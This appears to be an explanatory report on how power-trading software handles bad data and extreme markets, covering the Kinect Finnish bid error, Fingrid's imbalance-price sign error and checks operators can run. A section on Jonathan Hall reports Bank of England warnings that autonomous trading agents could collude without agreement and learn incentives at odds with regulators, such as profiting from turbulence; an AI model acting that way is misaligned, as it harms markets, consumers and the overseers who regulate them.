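### Substitutes for a bad value

The last valid value is the simplest substitute, but it becomes less accurate as it ages. Suppose the hypothetical wind firm's forecast for a given hour typically changes by 2 MW at each 15-minute update, in a random direction. After n missed updates, the typical gap between the old value and the current forecast is 2√n MW, which is 4 MW after one hour and 8 MW after four. If the firm can tolerate a gap of 5 MW, its software should discard the old value after six missed updates, or an hour and a half. During a weather front, the direction of the changes is no longer random, and six changes of 2 MW in the same direction add up to a gap of 12 MW.

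An outdated price is more dangerous than an outdated wind forecast. If the price feed freezes at €80 while the market rises to €100, an algorithm that offers to sell at €81 will find buyers immediately because its price is too low. When a price feed fails, the software should therefore stop placing new orders and cancel the ones already in the order book, because a pause alone could leave them there at the old price.

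Switching to a second supplier avoids old data but can create a false signal. If one weather service forecasts 45 MW for an hour and another forecasts 50 MW, the switch between them looks like a 5 MW rise. A strategy that trades on changes in the forecast will then sell 5 MWh even though neither forecast has changed, and buy it back when the first supplier returns. The firm can prevent this by recording the usual difference between the two suppliers and subtracting it at the switch.

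If both suppliers fail, the software can make a simpler forecast, for example by assuming that the turbines will keep producing what they produce now. That is reasonable for the next hour but unreliable for tomorrow's auction. The firm would also need to make smaller trades, because if the typical error doubles from 8 MW to 16 MW and it still trades the full change in the forecast, it will often be responding to forecast error.

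Placing no new orders is the last resort. It needs no data, but like a kill switch, it leaves any open position for someone to close by hand.

### Wrong units, signs and times

Software could repair some unit errors by itself, most plausibly those of a factor of 1,000, because almost nothing real changes that much in 15 minutes. But when a forecast drops by a factor of 4, say from 45 to 11.25, the supplier may have switched from megawatts to megawatt-hours per quarter-hour, or the wind may be dying down. If the software multiplies by 4 and the drop was real, it hides a shortfall of almost 34 MW. A person should therefore confirm the cause, usually by calling the supplier or checking the turbines' actual output.

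A wrong sign makes the software trade in the wrong direction, which doubles the imbalance the trade was meant to remove. Suppose the wind firm needs to buy 15 MWh, and one program records purchases as positive while the next reads positive numbers as sales. The firm sells 15 MWh and ends up 30 MWh short.

Checks on the size of values often miss time-stamp errors because every value is correct for some hour. If the true forecast rises from 45 MW at 18:00 to 60 MW at 19:00 and the series is stamped one hour early, the firm expects 60 MW at 18:00 and sells 15 MWh too much for that hour. The total for the day barely changes. Clock changes are a common cause. In Europe, the day the clocks go back in October has 100 quarter-hours and the day they go forward in March has 92, so a program that always expects 96 will misplace everything after the change. Software can check for this error by shifting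 the forecast an hour each way and testing which version best fits the output so far.

Correcting the data does not undo the trades that the software has already made using the wrong values. The person who steps in often has to start by finding every order placed since the fault began, which may be well before the alert, and recalculating the firm's position from there. In an auction, they may not be able to do this in time, because a firm can't withdraw its bid after the order book closes.

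### The Finnish bid of 23 November 2023

On Thursday 23 November 2023, the energy company Kinect Energy intended to buy electricity in Finland for the following day. Instead it offered to sell an average of 5,787 MW in every hour of that day. The offer resulted from a human error that multiplied one wind farm's production forecast by a thousand, according to the newspaper Suomenmaa's report *Onko tässä mennyt kilowatit ja megawatit sekaisin?* ("Did kilowatts and megawatts get mixed up here?"), which draws on Kinect's account to the Finnish regulator. A stand-in for the usual trader submitted the final bid to Nord Pool, the Nordic power exchange, without knowing about the error.

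The true forecast was probably about 6 MW. Multiplying that by 1,000 and subtracting whatever the firm meant to buy gives roughly the volume it offered. Pekka Salomaa of the industry association Finnish Energy, who raised the question about kilowatts and megawatts, said that all of Finland's wind turbines had peaked at a combined output of a little under 6,000 MW that winter. His explanation fits the factor of 1,000, but nobody has publicly confirmed it, because the released version of Kinect's account withholds the cause of the error as a trade secret.

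The Finnish government told other member states in the Council of the EU's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023) that the offer came to about half of the country's expected generation. It was priced at −€500 per MWh, the lowest the auction allows, so the firm was in effect willing to sell at any price. The market price fell to that floor for ten hours, from 14:00 to midnight. Temperatures were below zero throughout Finland and the wind was average, which would normally mean a clearly positive price. Bloomberg (2023) put Finland's average for the day at −€203, compared with €35 for the Nordic region, so the other 14 hours in Finland must have averaged about €9.

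The main danger was a power shortage, not the low price. The auction had filled Friday's schedule with wind power that did not exist, displacing real power stations. Kinect had "sold something they didn't have", Pontus de Mare of the Swedish grid operator Svenska kraftnät told Bloomberg. If the displaced stations had shut down and Kinect had abandoned its commitment, Finland would have lacked a large part of its electricity for half a day. The Finnish government feared that both would happen, partly because Kinect was a small company.

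### Repair in the intraday market

At 20:04 on Thursday, the Finnish grid operator Fingrid announced in *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices and no price steer* (2023) that the prices rested on an incorrect offer and did not reflect the state of the system. It had asked firms to submit their positions again in the intraday market, so that plants driven out by the false price would return. It also said it hoped consumers would use electricity as on any other Friday. Instead, demand rose to its highest level of the year, which the news agency's report in Suomenmaa attributes to the negative prices.

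Kinect started buying on Thursday evening and eventually bought back almost the whole volume, in effect paying power stations to produce the electricity it had sold from a wind farm that did not exist. Sellers asked about €70 to €80 per MWh, although the intraday price limit was close to €10,000 and they knew that one company had to buy. The grid operators blocked intraday trades from Finland towards Sweden on Friday to keep the system stable. Argus Media reported that the Finnish system stayed in balance that day, which Fingrid credited to active intraday trading.

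The reported loss was about €50 million, most of which can be calculated from the published prices. Kinect sold 5,787 × 24 ≈ 139,000 MWh at an average of −€203 per MWh, so it had to pay about €28 million to deliver electricity it didn't have. Buying the same amount at €75 per MWh cost roughly another €10 million, bringing the total to €38 million or €39 million. More expensive purchases or imbalance charges may account for the rest, but no public breakdown exists. Other firms lost money too.

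The power exchanges refused to correct the result. The Finnish government called the mistake obvious, estimated that the offer was about 100 times the normal size, and asked the European Commission to change the rules to allow and require exchanges to correct such offers. One argument for leaving results alone is that the auction calculates prices for much of Europe together, so removing one bid can change prices and flows in several countries after firms have begun to act on them. That argument is weaker against questioning a bid before the calculation, which the exchanges also did not do.

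### What would have stopped the bid

The public record doesn't show how automated Kinect's bidding was. On the day, the company blamed an "internal system error". It later said that there had been a human error in the forecast and that a person had submitted the bid. Both accounts could be true, since a person may have entered a wrong setting in a system that then scaled the forecast. It remains unclear whether software also turned the forecast into a bid, what the stand-in saw on the screen, and whether anyone else at the firm had noticed the problem. The case is therefore only weak evidence about trading algorithms, though it is good evidence about bad data.

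Several simple checks would have caught the error. An upper limit set at the wind farm's capacity would have rejected the forecast, whatever that capacity was, because no single farm in Finland could produce nearly as much as all of them together. A cap on order size would have worked even if the forecast had been accepted. If a normal offer was about 58 MW, as the government's factor of 100 implies, a cap of ten times that would have blocked nine-tenths of the volume, or all of it if the software rejected the whole order. The firm could also have checked whether the bid was to buy, as it had planned.

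A second forecast supplier would have helped only if the error arose before the software compared the two forecasts. If someone had multiplied the final forecast after that comparison, the suppliers would have agreed on 6 MW and the bid would still have been wrong. A check is therefore most reliable at the last step before the firm sends the order.

Nord Pool had its own "reasonability check", which compared orders with those of previous trading days. According to RME's *Request for information* (2023), a letter from the Norwegian energy regulator on behalf of all the Nordic regulators, the exchange had described this check at a meeting in June 2023. Five months later, an order about 100 times the normal size went through. Either the check missed it, or it produced a warning and nobody stopped the order. The regulators asked who had made which decisions, and how the exchange's collateral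 rules worked when prices were negative and sellers had to pay instead of being paid.

A person handled the bid between the faulty forecast and the exchange, but that step protects a firm only if the person has something to compare the number with. Someone who handled the Finnish bids every day would probably have found 5,787 MW absurd, but a stand-in may not have known what was normal and could have taken it for just another figure the system had prepared. Showing yesterday's volume next to today's would be an easy way to provide a comparison. Kinect says it has since introduced measures that prevent erroneous bids, but it has not disclosed them.

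### Two inquiries and a proposed fine

The regulators examined the exchange and the trading firm separately. The Norwegian regulator, RME, found that Nord Pool had not violated its obligations under the EU's rules for power exchanges and closed the case, but asked it to keep strengthening its measures against similar incidents (*Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland*, 8 October 2024). This outcome is consistent with the Finnish government's complaint that the rules themselves should require exchanges to act.

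The Finnish Energy Authority took longer, and its decision against Kinect Energy Sweden AB is dated 11 December 2025. ACER lists the decision as a breach of Article 5 of REMIT, which prohibits market manipulation. The authority submitted a proposal to Finland's Market Court rather than imposing a fine itself.

A costly accident can count as market manipulation. In a case about an incorrect gas order by Eneco Energy Trade, the Dutch regulator ACM explained that the definition covers an order that sends an incorrect or misleading price signal. Eneco agreed to repay what it had wrongly received so that the gas network company could pass the money on to firms that had overpaid that day. Kinect gained nothing from its error, but its order sent a more misleading price signal than most.

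The proposed fine is €9.25 million, according to *REMIT Fine in Finland* (2026), a report published on 29 April by the specialist site Energy Trading Regulation. The report doesn't name the company, but the figure almost certainly refers to Kinect. The report describes a Finnish case about erroneous orders that came to light in December, and Kinect's is the only Finnish decision among the sanctions that ACER lists for the four quarters to March 2026. In that list, the fine was still only a proposal. ACER's *Getting authorised to report REMIT data* (2026), a news page, announces a case report on erroneous orders in Finland, Latvia and Lithuania but mentions no court ruling.

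If the court accepts the proposal, the fine will be about seven times the total of the REMIT fines that ACER counted across the EU in the twelve months to March 2026. Even €9.25 million, though, would be less than a fifth of what the error had already cost Kinect. *REMIT fine in Lithuania* (Aviv, 2026) describes a much smaller fine of €21,500 for Litgrid, the Lithuanian grid operator, over a mistaken sell order in 2022.

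### A wrong sign for 112 days

Kinect's error was so large that everyone in the market knew about it within hours. A small error in official data can last much longer. Fingrid's *Error in imbalance pricing* (2025) reports that some of the grid operator's imbalance prices were wrong for 112 days, from 6 May to 25 August 2025. The cause was a configuration error that gave one value in the calculation the wrong sign. Fingrid announced the error on 5 September.

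The error affected quarter-hours in which the grid mostly had too much electricity and Fingrid was paying for or ordering reductions. Part of the imbalance price then comes from an average over the energy in the automatic reserve market, weighted by volume. The average includes activations that Fingrid avoided, which it values at the Finnish day-ahead price, and this was the value with the wrong sign. A simplified calculation with invented figures shows the effect. Take 80 MWh of activated reserves at €20 and 20 MWh of avoided activation at €30:

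Correct: (80 × 20 + 20 × 30) / 100 = €22

Wrong sign: (80 × 20 − 20 × 30) / 100 = €10

Both results are ordinary electricity prices. The feed was on time, the unit was right and the values kept changing. No second supplier could contradict the price, because Fingrid's calculation defines it. The error occurred in fewer than 5% of quarter-hours, at most about 540 of the 10,752 in the period, so a test for lasting drift would have had little to detect. A firm could have found the error by recalculating the price from its components, but few would have a reason to check the grid operator's arithmetic. Fingrid did not explain in its notice how it discovered the problem.

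The payments were fairly easy to correct. In the illustration, a firm that was 5 MWh short would have paid €50 instead of €110 and would later be billed for the other €60. eSett, the company that handles Nordic imbalance settlement, corrected its data back to 6 May and was to adjust the invoices. According to Fingrid's notice, the error had also affected payments for one type of frequency reserve.

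Trading decisions are harder to correct. The erroneously low prices made being short of electricity during a grid surplus look cheaper than it was, and a firm may have held such positions for that reason. A forecasting model trained on that summer's prices would keep reproducing the error after Fingrid had fixed the calculation. No automatic fallback deals with this, because the live feed is correct by then. Someone at the firm has to read the notice, load the corrected prices and retrain the model.

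## Why do trading models fail in extreme markets?

A trading model can lose money even when all its data are correct. During a market event (a real and unusual change in supply, demand, prices or market rules), the patterns in the model's training data may no longer describe the market, even though every data feed works. Switching to a second data supplier doesn't help, because both suppliers report the same unusual but accurate numbers.

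### Too few extreme days to learn from

In a hypothetical example, a firm trains a price model on three years of data that include one five-day cold spell. The spell contributes 480 quarter-hours of data, but they all share the same weather, power station outages and rush to buy gas, so the model has only one example of how a cold spell unfolds.

Training also usually minimises the model's average error, which gives those days little weight if the errors are absolute. Being off by €200 on each of the five days adds only 200 × 5/1,095, or about €0.91, to the average. Making the model €1 more accurate on ordinary days therefore reduces the average more than predicting the whole cold spell correctly. If the errors are squared instead, the five days contribute about 183 to the average, against about 100 from ordinary errors of €10, so the cold spell influences the model more than the rest of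 the three years. To avoid this, developers often cap or compress extreme prices before training, which improves the model on most days but makes it even worse at predicting a spike.

Some models, such as the collection of decision trees that Agrawal and O'Sullivan tested on British prices, can't predict a price outside the range of their training data. Prices can move above or below that range. In April 2020, for example, the price of a US oil future fell below zero.

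### Selling into the British cold spell of March 2018

In March 2018 a spell of freezing weather, nicknamed the Beast from the East, pushed short-term power and gas prices in Britain sharply higher. Aaron Lally, managing partner of the trading house VEST Energy, was trading short-term power with AI algorithms at the time. Lally, in *Are algorithms the ‘Holy Grail’ of battery asset trading and optimisation?*, recalls that the algorithms' instruction was to sell every settlement period that week, even as prices climbed. (A settlement period in Britain is half an hour.)

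Lally doesn't explain the sell signal in detail, but a common design would produce it. In that design, the signal to sell gets stronger as the price rises further above the model's estimate of a fair price, even if the estimate is wrong. Suppose a model puts the fair price at £50 per MWh because prices have stayed near £50 for years. At £70 electricity looks expensive, so the algorithm sells 10 MWh, then another 10 at £100 and another 10 at £150. If the firm then has to buy the 30 MWh back at £200, it loses £2,800.

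Experienced traders limited the losses on the first day, and the desk then stopped all algorithmic trading. People traded by hand instead, successfully according to Lally, but at lower volume because the market was so volatile. The desk kept running the algorithms as a test, without letting them trade, and they continued to do badly. The desk resumed algorithmic trading in late March. An internal investigation found that years of low volatility had biased the models and that the data contained very few such events. Some of the traders, by contrast, had worked through a similar episode in March 2013.

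Running the algorithms without real money was sensible because it showed how they would have performed on the days when people were in charge. But Lally gives no profit or loss figures for either the people or the algorithms, and no data to support his claim that traders elsewhere who used algorithms with no override took heavy losses. This is one trader's account, and his company sells the combination of algorithms and experienced traders that the article recommends. The basic story is plausible because it fits what is known about models trained on calm periods, but the article can't show how much the intervention was worth.

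The article describes a second failure, under way when Lally wrote it. Unpredictable demand had again disrupted the price models, and the British grid operator was calling on batteries less often. Battery owners still earned substantial revenue from ancillary services, which involve being on hand to help keep the grid stable. Firms relied less on algorithms for these services.

### When spare capacity runs out

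Electricity prices can jump because, in the day-ahead auction, all sellers receive the price of the most expensive offer needed to meet demand. The next table shows an invented market, with the cheapest offers at the top.

| Source | Capacity (MW) | Running total (MW) | Offer (€/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, solar and nuclear | 30,000 | 30,000 | 10 |
| Efficient gas plants | 20,000 | 50,000 | 80 |
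| Older gas plants | 8,000 | 58,000 | 110 |
| Oil-fired plants | 2,000 | 60,000 | 400 |
| Factories that cut their use for a fee | 1,000 | 61,000 | 2,000 |

At a demand of 57,500 MW, older gas plants set the price at €110. If demand rises by 1,000 MW, or 1.7%, oil-fired plants have to run and the price jumps to €400. Another 2,000 MW brings in the factories and raises the price to €2,000. By then, demand has risen by about 5% and the price has multiplied by 18. On a mild day with demand at 40,000 MW, the same rise would not have changed the price.

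A model trained mostly on mild days will miss a sudden jump in price. Suppose its training data include prices of €80 at 48,000 MW and €110 at 56,000 MW, and it fits a straight line through the two points. The line rises by €3.75 for every extra 1,000 MW, so at 60,500 MW the model predicts €127 when the true price is €2,000.

A shortfall in wind has the same effect as a rise in demand. If wind farms produce 3,000 MW less than forecast, every running total in the table falls by 3,000 MW, and a demand of 57,500 MW is enough to bring in the factories. Neither the demand nor the wind output needs to be unusual by itself, so checking each input separately may not trigger an alert. The spare capacity left once demand is met is a more useful number, and a model given this number as an input can at least learn that prices rise when it is small.

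Models have more trouble learning how far prices will rise, because the last few offers depend on plant owners' decisions. The owner of an oil-fired plant who knows that the market needs it may ask for €1,500 instead of €400. Past price data include few such cases, and the owner may behave differently next time.

### Texas, February 2021

If demand in the invented market exceeds 61,000 MW, no price will balance supply and demand, and the grid operator has to disconnect customers. The Texas grid operator had to do this in February 2021, when a winter storm disabled power stations and gas supplies just as people turned up their heating.

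Disconnected customers no longer count as demand, so the power cuts led the pricing software to understate the shortage. In an order of 15 February, the Public Utility Commission of Texas observed that prices had at times been as low as about $1,200 per MWh while the grid operator, ERCOT, was cutting customers off. The commission directed ERCOT to make prices reflect the scarcity, which raised them to the market's cap of $9,000.

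A model trained on market behaviour might have learned how Texan prices respond to cold weather and plant outages, but it could not have inferred from past prices that the regulator was about to overrule the market's calculation. If anything, falling demand and a price of $1,200 pointed to cheaper electricity. For a firm that was 100 MWh short in a given hour, the regulator's order raised the cost of covering the shortfall from $120,000 to $900,000.

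A trader who had read the order would have predicted the next price better than any forecasting model, but could not have known how long prices would stay at the cap. ERCOT kept them there until the morning of 19 February, more than a day after it had stopped ordering power cuts.

### Relations that stop holding

Models also depend on relations between prices, and these can stop holding while each price remains plausible. A gas plant that turns half its fuel's energy into electricity burns 2 MWh of gas for every MWh of power. As long as such plants set the power price, it rises by about €2 when the gas price rises by €1, and a model will learn this from almost any year of data. But in the invented market above, once the factories are needed, the power price is €2,000 whatever gas costs.

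The same problem affects hedges, which are trades meant to offset the risk of a position the firm already holds. Suppose a firm owns a cargo of gas and sells futures against it, so that a fall in the cargo's value is matched by a gain on the futures. The risk that remains is

σ_hedged = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical daily changes in the two prices and ρ is their correlation. If both changes are €10 and the correlation is 0.95, the remaining risk is about €3. If the correlation falls to 0.5, the risk is €10, the same as with no hedge. If volatility doubles as well, it is €20, more than six times what the firm's software may still show.

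Energy traders met this problem during the war in Iran, which began at the end of February 2026 and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas. In early April, cargoes of North Sea crude for delivery within 10 to 30 days cost $141 a barrel, while oil futures had peaked at $119.50, according to a Guardian article republished by Alpha Southeast Asia. Sebastian Barrack, head of commodities at the hedge fund Citadel, argued that cash prices reflected the immediate shortage, while futures reflected the expectation that it would ease, as reported in Argus Media's *Markets underestimate US-Iran volatility shock* (2026). On that reading, an algorithm that bought futures because they looked cheap next to physical oil would have misread the gap. Becker (2026) similarly writes in *What Goldman’s commodities head learned from Iran war* that market hedges faltered and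 physical delivery became all-important.

### Many firms with the same signal

A model may be right about the market and still lose money because other firms' models produce the same trades. For example, ten wind firms might receive the same new forecast and each need to buy 15 MWh. The order book offers 40 MWh at €100 per MWh, 40 at €120, 40 at €160 and 40 at €250. One firm alone would pay €100 per MWh. When all ten buy at once, they pay €151 per MWh on average, and the last 30 MWh cost €250 each. An algorithm that follows price trends may then buy too, even though it has no shortfall to cover. Tests on past data usually miss this effect because they assume that neither the firm's orders nor its rivals' reactions would have changed the recorded prices.

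Risk limits can make firms act alike even if their forecasts differ. Many firms cap their value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a position could lose in a day, leaving aside the very worst days. Under a simple version that ignores the worst 5% of days, the largest position a firm may hold is

position = limit / (1.65 × σ)

where σ is the typical daily price change. With a limit of €330,000 and a σ of €2 per MWh, the firm can hold 100,000 MWh. If σ rises to €8, it can hold only 25,000 and has to shed the rest, whatever its view of the market. Its trades then push the price further, and σ rises again.

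A fourfold rise in volatility is realistic. Barrack said that oil and gas volatility rose by about 300% in the first weeks of the war. In Argus Media's *Volatility limits liquidity in energy paper markets* (2026), traders described the resulting loop in at least four markets, including natural gas. One said that participants normally trade against sharp price moves, but that tighter limits were weakening this "natural brake". Open contracts in gasoil futures fell by 17% between the start of the war and 10 March. This is much less than the three-quarters fall in the illustration, probably partly because many firms had not been using their full limit and most VaR models average over a longer period. The loop can occur without AI or trading algorithms.

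### Jonathan Hall on AI trading agents

AI could make the problem worse if many firms train similar models on similar data. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, raised this concern in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* The speech was about "deep trading agents", neural networks that can output trading orders. According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*, his two main risks are that the agents could create a brittle and highly correlated market, and that their incentives could diverge from those of regulators and the public. For example, an agent rewarded only for profit might learn that it earns more in turbulent markets.

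In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In "Principals and Agents", a speech to a quantitative finance workshop on 11 November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

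Trading agents can collude without any agreement. Two agents that learn by trial and error may each find that undercutting the other starts a price war that costs more than it gains, so both keep their prices high. Liquidity is at risk because the agents that normally offer to buy and sell could all withdraw at once, for instance if a jump in volatility takes each past its limit. A firm that urgently needs to close a position would then find few orders to trade against.

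Hall's colleagues share the concern. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in April 2026 that the Bank would test for herding that could amplify selloffs (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June she warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). The committee examined the same possibility in its November assessment (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

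These are warnings about what could happen in finance as a whole. They don't document a crisis caused by AI agents or measure the risk in power markets. Short-term power trading has some features that would make similar reactions more likely, since many firms rely on the same weather forecasts and the order book for a single quarter-hour is thin. Unlike share markets, though, power markets have spare plants whose owners have a reason to sell once the price exceeds their running costs, which slows a price rise until those plants run out.

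### Rumours and the gas market in 2026

The gas market during the Iran war may offer the most recent example of such reactions. On 9 March, the main European gas contract opened about 29% higher at nearly €70 per MWh, then eased to around €60 within hours, according to S&P Global's *European gas price jumps near Eur70/MWh as Iran war enters second week* (2026). These figures imply a previous close of about €54, so more than half of the jump had disappeared by mid-morning.

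The energy analyst Tobias Federico blames algorithms for swings like this. He said in a June interview that they trade automatically on information from social media, and that consumers bear part of the cost (ntv, *Ob die Gerüchte überhaupt Sinn ergeben, ist für den Algorithmus total egal* ["Whether the rumours make any sense at all is completely irrelevant to the algorithm"], 2026).

An algorithm that trades on a rumour may be working as its owner intended. Suppose a post claims that a gas terminal has been hit. If the claim has a 10% chance of being true and a real attack would raise the price by €20, the price should rise by about €2. But if other algorithms are going to buy as though the attack were certain, a firm can profit by buying first and selling a minute later. Its profit then depends only on whether others react to the rumour. A pause would protect firms whose algorithms react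 late, but the fastest firms would have no reason to stop.

Some evidence from the oil market supports Federico. In Transport Topics' *Oil Traders Fatigued by Wild Price Swings Pull Back Flows*, Scott Shelton, an energy specialist at the broker TP ICAP, said in late March that most people had cut their risk or got out, which "leaves the oil market to the algos competing on trading headlines". Barrack also said that political messages often triggered sharp moves without any change in physical supply, according to Hedgeweek's *Trump social media posts have reshaped oil trading dynamics, says Citadel*.

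In the same Transport Topics article, evidence from the analytics firm Kpler counts against his view. High volatility had driven away some algorithmic traders as well as human ones. Trend-following funds, the algorithmic traders best known for amplifying price moves, had mostly stopped reacting. They held on to large bets on higher oil prices and moved their stop-loss levels (the prices at which they would automatically sell) far from the market price. Kpler thought that only relatively high-frequency strategies were still active, and that these don't usually accelerate price moves.

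People were also reading the posts. Barrack follows President Trump's social media feed in real time because it affects energy prices, so a price jump after a post doesn't show that software caused it. Other explanations for the volatility include the VaR limits and the larger cash deposits that exchanges demanded. Citadel pointed to trading by people who don't specialise in oil, according to S&P Global (2026).

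Much of the rise in gas prices had a physical cause. A fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas used to pass through Hormuz, and in early July traffic there was at about 30% of its pre-war level, Argus Media reported. The European price rose by 6% on 7 July after attacks on ships, including one carrying gas. In September it reached its highest level since late 2022 (Diemer, 2026, *Europäischer Gaspreis erreicht höchsten Stand seit Ende 2022*). False rumours can move a price for minutes or hours, but they are a poor explanation for a rise that lasts months.

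Federico's claim is therefore plausible for short swings but weak as an explanation of the price level. Testing it would require comparing how software and people traded in the seconds after a false post, using order records with precise times. No such analysis of the 2026 gas market seems to be public.

There also seems to be no public account of a trading desk switching off its algorithms during the war, as Lally's did in 2018. Some desks may have done so quietly, since a firm has little to gain from announcing that its software failed. The closest documented response came from the trend-following funds, which kept their positions and loosened their limits. A tight stop-loss would have made them sell in every brief dip.

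### What people can add, and what they lack

A person can use information that is missing from the price history, such as an order from a regulator or knowledge of how a physical shortage develops. If a post announces that Hormuz is reopening, a gas trader can check how many tankers are moving and work out that their cargoes will take weeks to reach Europe. There is then little reason for the price of gas for tomorrow to fall. Barrack similarly said that faster news had not reduced the need to analyse physical flows and stocks.

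Software can also read notices and news, and a language model could judge whether a rumour makes sense. But if many firms used the same few models, their algorithms might all make the same mistake at once, a risk Hall and Breeden warn about.

Having the information isn't enough. In an example from the Guardian article, an analyst at a large European energy company had told its oil trader for weeks to prepare for a war with Iran. The trader thought the market was oversupplied and prices were already too high, bet on a fall, and lost millions after the first strikes. The British algorithms made much the same mistake in 2018. Barrack said the market as a whole put the chance of a disruptive event at around 50% to 70% before the war, but still badly underestimated how volatile prices would become.

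People are also slow. On 23 March, gasoil futures fell by more than 10% in the half-hour after President Trump's first comments about peace talks, then partly recovered to end the day 4.5% lower. An operator who owned gasoil and spent that half-hour confirming the news before selling would have lost more than twice as much as one who did nothing.

Rare events are scarce in traders' experience as well as in training data. The two British episodes that Lally describes were five years apart, so a trader hired in 2014 would have faced the second with no more experience than the algorithms had. Experience of one crisis can also mislead traders in the next. In 2022, according to Barrack, gas volatility rose by about 500% and the deposits that exchanges required rose roughly fifteenfold, which forced some firms to sell because they couldn't find the cash. Firms had larger reserves in 2026, so a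 trader who expected as much forced selling would probably have overestimated it.

Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person for every action an AI agent takes. A week of British power trading has 336 settlement periods, and nobody could research the physical causes behind each price. Lally's desk needed its traders' judgement for far fewer decisions: whether to stop the algorithms after the first day, how much to trade by hand, and when to switch the algorithms back on.

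## How can an operator tell a data fault from a real market event?

An operator can't tell from the size of a price whether it is real. On 3 December 2026, a lull in wind and sun pushed the German electricity price as high as €994.19 per MWh, with an average of €558.05 for the day (Enkhardt, 2026, *Dunkelflaute lässt Strompreis auf Höchstwert von 994,19 Euro pro Megawattstunde steigen* ["Lull in wind and sun pushes electricity price to a high of €994.19 per megawatt-hour"]). In June 2024, a failed software upgrade at an exchange raised the German daily average to €492. An operator could reasonably have suspected a data fault both times, but both prices were real and firms had to pay them.

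An operator therefore has to find out whether the displayed price is a true price and, if it is, whether the conditions behind it will last. A mistaken bid can set a true price, as Kinect's did in Finland. The table lists the checks in a workable order, with rough estimates of how long each takes.

| Check | Where to look | Time | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the feed alive? | Time stamps, other products on the same feed, the login to the exchange | Seconds | An old value with a new time stamp looks alive |
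| Does an independent source agree? | The exchange's website, a second data supplier, a broker's quotes | A minute | Both sources may share an origin, or describe different markets |
| Is there a physical or legal cause? | Exchange messages, outage notices, grid frequency, weather forecasts, regulators' orders | A minute to an hour | Notices arrive late, and some power station is nearly always out of service |
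| Are others trading at this price? | Completed trades, their volume, brokers | Minutes | An erroneous order also leads to real trades |

Operators start with quick checks because these resolve many alerts. If every product on a feed stopped updating at 14:10 and a second supplier's prices look normal, the operator doesn't need to check the weather for an explanation. But a feed can also stop because the exchange itself has failed, which affects every firm that trades there. The operator can check for this by trying the exchange's website from another connection or phoning a broker.

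### What a second feed is worth

Suppose that 5% of a firm's price-spike alerts are real and the rest are data faults. A second feed shows the same spike for 95% of the real events and 2% of the faults. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 alerts, 50 are real and 950 are faults, so the second feed agrees with 47.5 real events and 19 faults. The chance that an alert is real once the second feed agrees is

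47.5 / (47.5 + 19) ≈ 71%

If the second feed disagrees, the chance of a real event falls to 2.5 / (2.5 + 931), or about 0.3%. If it agrees, there is still almost a three in ten chance of a fault, because faults outnumbered real events by 19 to 1.

Working in odds makes it easier to add more evidence. The odds of a real event start at 1 to 19. Agreement multiplies them by 0.95/0.02 = 47.5, which gives 2.5 to 1. Agreement from a third feed that is equally good and fully independent multiplies them by 47.5 again.

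Checking a third feed adds little evidence if it comes from the same supplier as the second. Both may pass through the same server, so a fault that has reached one has usually reached the other. Suppose that, when the second feed agrees with the first, the third also agrees in 99% of real events and 90% of faults. The third feed's agreement then multiplies the odds of a real event by only 0.99/0.90 = 1.1.

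| Evidence (illustration) | Odds of a real event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The alert alone | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| A second, independent feed agrees | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| A third feed, from the same supplier as the second, also agrees | 2.75 to 1 | 73% |
| A third feed, from an unrelated supplier, agrees instead | 119 to 1 | 99% |

Whether two sources are independent depends on the fault. Comparing a data supplier's price with the one on the exchange's website can reveal an error in the supplier's software, but not one in the exchange's calculation.

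News reports can also share an origin. After the decoupling of June 2024, several media outlets blamed a power cut. EPEX SPOT's *Rectification following false news reports* (2024) traced these articles to an old message about a different incident, which the exchange had sent to its members and kept in its online archive under 2011. Anyone looking for a physical cause that week would have found several reports that agreed but were all wrong.

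The 5% starting probability that an alert is real also changes with the weather. *Europe Power Prices Shoot Above €600 as Wind Collapses* (Brendel and Wertz, 2026) reported on 9 November that German prices had passed €600 in some evening quarter-hours, and that forecasters expected little wind or sun until Wednesday. If half of the alerts in such a week are real, agreement between two feeds raises the probability to 98%, and disagreement lowers it to about 5%. Operators should therefore take the morning's weather forecast into account when they interpret an evening alert.

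### Outage notices and grid frequency

A sudden loss of supply is the physical cause an operator most often needs to confirm. EU rules require the owners of power stations and cables to publish unplanned outages, and Great Britain has similar rules. In *Assessing the potential profitability of automated power market trading using event signals*, Bowcutt, Denvir and colleagues put the average delay before a formal notice at 15 minutes. Sensors that measure grid frequency can detect the loss in under a minute.

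The frequency responds quickly because the generators in gas, coal and nuclear power stations rotate in step with the grid, which in Europe runs at 50 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). When one station trips, the others keep supplying customers by drawing on the energy of their own rotation. They slow down, and the frequency drops at an initial rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost power and E the energy stored in the rotating machines. If a grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 1,000 MW, the frequency starts to fall by 0.125 Hz per second. With half the stored energy, it falls twice as fast. To work out how much power the grid has lost, the software therefore needs an estimate of E as well as the frequency. The commercial system in the study gets one by feeding small, deliberate changes of power into the grid and measuring the response.

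The study describes a cable failure on 8 June 2023, when an interconnector importing power to Britain tripped. Electricity for delivery between 11:00 and 11:30 had been trading at around £47 per MWh. The price had reached £90 by the time the formal notice appeared at 10:41:28, and it later peaked at £110. An operator who relied on outage notices would have seen the price almost double with no explanation, but a frequency alert would have provided one near the start.

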